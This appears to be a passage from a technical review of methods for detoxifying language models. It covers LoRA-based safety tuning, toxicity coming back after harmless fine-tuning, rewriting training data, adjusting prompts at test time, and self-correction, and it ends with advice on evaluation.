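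Refusing harmful requests seems to be a task of the second kind, since earlier researchers had found that a single direction inside a model can control it. Detoxification could be similar, because subtracting one direction achieved much of DPO's effect in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But subtracting it left some toxicity in every model, and no one direction is likely to cover stereotypes about many different groups. The fact that rank 1 works for refusals therefore does not show that it is enough to remove bias.

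*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* also reports that LoRA did not balance safety and ordinary instruction-following well in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. The safety tests used only direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on about 4,000 jailbreak examples, using both of the usual training objectives, supervised training on refusals and DPO. It argues that LoRA makes safety training cheaper and preserves general performance better. It also presents the adapter as a module that developers can plug in, though this makes it easy to remove.

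### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

People who later modify a detoxified model can also fine-tune it with little compute. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally undo developers' detoxification. In October 2024 they took six small instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft and used LoRA to train each on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples of tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text. They made one pass through it on a single modest graphics chip, then tested the models with the 2,400 prompts and the hate-speech classifier described earlier.

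| Model | Base model | Developer's tuned version | After LoRA on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

(Microsoft did not release the base versions of its Phi models.)

Toxicity rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models. Gemma-2B changed most, producing eight times as many toxic outputs as before. On the prompts that Perspective had rated severely toxic, its rate of toxic outputs rose from 1.5% to 14.6%. The drop for the sixth model, Llama-2, is reported as 0.1 points in the paper's text and 0.5 in its table, but the statistical analysis found no credible difference in either direction.

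The results for particular groups are much less certain, because Hawkins and colleagues used only 100 prompts each for race, gender, age and religion. After training on Dolly, Llama-3.1 produced toxic text for 6% of the religion prompts, down from 9%, a difference of three outputs. Phi-3-mini's rate on the gender prompts rose from 5% to 15%, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 2 to 18 points. With six models and four subjects there were 24 comparisons, so a few large changes could occur by chance.

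The researchers also tested 12 versions of these models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. A version's purpose was a poor guide to its toxicity. An "uncensored" Llama-2 was toxic on 10.0% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for Meta's version, while a Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse less was toxic on only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for Google's version. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B was toxic on 2.4%, about twice the rate of Google's version. On the severely toxic prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 tuned for German was less toxic than Meta's, and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic. None of the 12 came with published safety results, so someone downloading the customer-support model would not have been warned that it was more toxic than the original.

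The study used only LoRA, so it does not show that LoRA is a worse way to adapt a detoxified model than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might have raised toxicity more. Hawkins and colleagues cite research by Biderman and colleagues in which models trained with LoRA lost less of their earlier ability outside the training subject than fully fine-tuned models did.

### Old behaviour or new behaviour

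The toxicity seen after fine-tuning on Dolly could be left over from the base model because the developers' detoxification had not removed it, or Dolly could have created it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the models' toxicity rates to tell which. A model that was forgetting its safety training should move towards its own base model's rate, whereas models that were learning from Dolly should all end up at about the same rate.

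Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B fit the first explanation, since each finished just below its base model. Gemma-2B finished 3.8 points above its base model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 5.2 points, so forgetting cannot be the whole cause. Llama-2 stayed 3.4 points below its base model and showed no sign of returning to it. All six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and ended between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. But the four known base rates were also fairly close together, and six models are too few to decide between the explanations.

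Training the base models on Dolly as well would have been more informative. If the base Gemma-2B had also risen to about 8.8%, Dolly would be the likely cause. If it had stayed at 5.0%, the increase would seem to depend on something about Google's tuned version. Comparing individual prompts would also help, because two models can have the same total and fail on different prompts. If the base model gave an abusive continuation, the tuned model avoided it and the Dolly version gave it again, that would be good evidence that the base model's behavior had returned.

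Fine-tuning on Dolly could have raised toxicity without teaching the models anything abusive. It may have weakened a tendency that had kept toxic output down, such as treating a toxic opening as a quotation. Harmless news comments seem to have had this effect in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues. The abuse would then still come from pretraining, even if a model ended up more toxic than its base version.

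Research on harmful requests supports this kind of explanation. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning. Afterwards, the activations still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they showed more signs of compliance. The models could still distinguish harmful requests but had a greater tendency to answer them. This evidence concerns refusals, and toxic continuations may behave differently.

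*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons why safety training is so easily lost. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change to those tokens can undo it. Another is "elasticity", a model's tendency to revert towards its pretrained behaviour because there was far more pretraining data than safety data. Elasticity would explain the Llama-3.1 result but not the Gemma-2B one.

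### Later tests of the same problem

The problem also occurs in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on Dolly with rank-128 LoRA, then gave them harmful requests without a jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, their harmfulness scores were 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers describe as substantial increases.

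They repeated the test on models from which they had first pruned weights associated with harmful responses. After training on Dolly, the pruned models scored 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. Pruning therefore made the safety training last longer, though the benefit shrank from an 88% reduction in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. They used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is high even for LoRA, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

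Fine-tuning can make a model answer more harmful requests without making its language more toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used Perspective to score the answers that fine-tuned models gave to harmful requests. For a Mistral model, the average and maximum toxicity both rose with fine-tuning. A Llama model complied with more of the requests as training continued, but the toxicity of its answers barely changed. Detecting both problems requires measuring refusals as well as toxicity.

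How much a model forgets depends partly on training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B could forget a great deal during supervised fine-tuning, but that suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Performance on older tasks collapsed above a critical learning rate. Below that rate, smaller batches usually worked at least as well as larger ones. An extra pass at a lower learning rate did not fully match the new-task gains from a higher one. The study concerned general abilities, and detoxification might be more fragile. Still, someone who fine-tunes a detoxified model has good reason to try a lower learning rate before concluding that the detoxification cannot last.

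### Rewriting the training data

If detoxification through fine-tuning is easy to undo, an obvious alternative is to remove toxicity before the model learns it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue for rewriting toxic documents instead of deleting them, which would keep their useful content. Their method has a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, rewrite each text while a smaller model trained on hate speech shows which words to avoid. At each step, the method lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriting model:

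$$s'_i = s_i - \alpha\,|t_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the rewriting model's score for token $i$ and $t_i$ is the toxic model's score. The factor $\alpha$ grows as the two models' predictions diverge, so the method intervenes more strongly where toxic wording is more likely. It produces 18 versions of each text and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues fully fine-tuned pretrained models on 640 rewritten examples from the hate-speech dataset by Vidgen and colleagues. They did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, so their experiment does not show whether a model that never saw the originals would be less toxic or stay detoxified for longer.

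The fine-tuning cut the share of ToxiGen prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL and from 55% to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting figure as 42%, but that is the score of rival methods.) GPT2-XL also improved on prompts about disability, from 40% to 19%, although the researchers had left that subject out of the training text.

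However, the models' writing became worse. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama-2 7B, and the text became much more repetitive. With Llama-2, an older and simpler way of combining the two models' scores reduced toxicity slightly more than the rewriting method did and raised perplexity less, to 14.8.

Rewriting text while keeping its meaning can also preserve its prejudice. One source text used a slur to say that Jews were in charge, and the rewritten version dropped the slur but still said that "the Jews have taken control". A toxicity classifier might well accept this sentence, though it expresses the same conspiracy theory as the original. Shao and colleagues did not test whether their models had become less biased.

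*IF-GUIDE* (2025) shows that a method based on training data can harm fluency less. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular training data contributes to a behaviour, to guide training away from toxicity. Fine-tuning with this method raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. But greatly reducing toxicity required training on about 400 million tokens, whereas the 640 rewritten texts contained fewer than 170,000.

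### Changing the prompt while the model runs

A developer can also leave the model alone and intervene each time it writes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, do this by slightly changing the embeddings of the user's prompt. If $X$ is the set of embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ is the toxicity score of the continuation it leads to, their method tries $N$ small random changes $U_i$ of size $\mu$ and estimates which direction would raise the score:

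$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

It then moves the embeddings slightly in the opposite direction and repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words.

On 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the method cut the share for which GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation in three tries from 63.9% to 0.3%, while raising perplexity from 4.1 to 5.5. No rival method had a rate nearly as low at a similar perplexity. But the method optimises Perspective's score until it drops below 0.5, and the researchers counted toxic outputs using Perspective with the same threshold, so the near-zero rate is partly a result of how the method works. The method also did better than its rivals at similar perplexity when they measured toxicity with Detoxify, which is more convincing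 evidence.

The method requires no training but adds computation to every answer. With Llama 3.1-8B, each round of adjustment requires 17 trial continuations, and most prompts need a few rounds. The whole process took up to nine seconds, compared with about one second for a competing method that adjusts the choice of words with a reward model. The main experiments used a very low temperature, and higher temperatures require more trials.

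The method never changes the weights, so all of the original toxicity remains in the model and returns as soon as an operator switches the method off. For the same reason, a later fine-tune cannot erase the protection, though it might make the method's settings less suitable. Operators will need to choose another scorer once Perspective closes. Saglam and Kalogerias took some of their prompts from BOLD, a dataset designed to measure bias, but they scored the continuations only for toxicity and fluency and did not compare groups.

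### Training a model on its own corrections

The self-reflective method by Zhang and colleagues changes the model's weights, using DPO on pairs of toxic and rewritten text that the model produces itself. The model first lists words that often appear in its toxic output, such as "lazy" or "stupid". When it generates one of these words, it checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it.

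The method halved the toxicity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and cut the share of toxic outputs from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models scored about the same or slightly better on a test of general knowledge. Perplexity rose from 1.9 to 4.4 for Llama-3.1 and from 2.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, but fell slightly for Llama-3.2. Llama-3.2 also became better at identifying veiled hate speech in tweets, with accuracy rising from 76% to 84%, so it did not become less toxic by losing the ability to recognize toxicity.

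Generating the data is slow. Llama-3.1-8B took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts, so the 20,000 in the main experiment would take almost two days at that rate. But a developer only has to do this once and does not need human annotators.

These reductions were measured on ToxiGen prompts like those used in training. On ParaDetox prompts, the same Llama-3.2-3B model improved only from 9.2% to 7.3%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen. ParaDetox may leave less room for improvement, because even a model trained on pairs made from its sentences reached only 6.4%. The rewriting instructions included avoiding stereotypes, which is an advantage over rewriting that only preserves meaning, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the trained models were less biased.

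The three methods from 2026 are hard to rank because the studies used different models, prompts and ways of calculating perplexity. Changing the prompt embeddings gave the lowest toxicity rate but slows every answer. Fine-tuning on rewritten text was quick but seems to have damaged the writing most. Self-correction preserved general knowledge but generalized weakly to new prompts. None of the three studies tested for bias as well as toxicity, or fine-tuned the detoxified models again to see whether the improvement lasted.

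### Checks for a cheaply detoxified model

A developer who detoxifies a model with an adapter should first tune the learning rate, trying several values around ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. This would show whether the adapter has barely learned its training data, as probably happened in the experiment by Das and colleagues, or whether the rate is too high, which sharply reduced LoRA's accuracy in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. The developer should compare the settings on general ability as well as toxicity, since the least toxic version may also have forgotten the most.

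Toxicity that remains after tuning may come from the adapter or from the data and objective. Fully fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family can help separate these causes with a reasonable amount of compute. If the fully tuned small model stays as toxic as one tuned with LoRA, a larger adapter is unlikely to help and the developer should look at the data instead. The result may not carry over exactly to the full-sized model, since the effect of adapter rank depended on model size in the study of the misalignment persona.

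The test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts and take different forms, including questions, instructions and unfinished sentences. Otherwise a developer could wrongly assume that the 76% reduction on ToxiGen in the self-correction experiment applies to other prompts too. Some of the prompts should be harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that has become less toxic by refusing too much.

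Using two scorers that work differently, such as a classifier and a language-model judge, can reveal an improvement that only one of them detects. Two classifiers trained on the same comments would probably make the same errors. A second scorer matters most when the first also helped select the training data. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose among the rewritten texts and to grade the models trained on them, so any insult that Detoxify misses could have passed both stages. Where the scorers disagree, people should label a sample of the detoxified model's own outputs, because a classifier's accuracy can change once the obvious abuse is gone.

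Bias needs its own tests, with enough prompts for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in toxic output about one group, a developer needs about 430 prompts on that group both before and after training, not 100. Measuring toxicity rates by group would still miss the rewritten claim about Jews because it contains no slur. Indirect tests, ideally ones that resemble the model's intended use, can catch stereotypes like this and those that a model rejects when asked for its opinion but repeats in a task.

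These tests apply only to the version the developer tested. Anyone who fine-tunes it again should repeat the tests, even if the new data is harmless, and should keep the earlier outputs so that the same scorer can grade both sets. Around 120 prompts would usually be enough to detect a change as large as Gemma-2B's after fine-tuning on Dolly, but detecting a rise as small as Llama-3.1's, from 4.1% to 7.3%, would take about 800.
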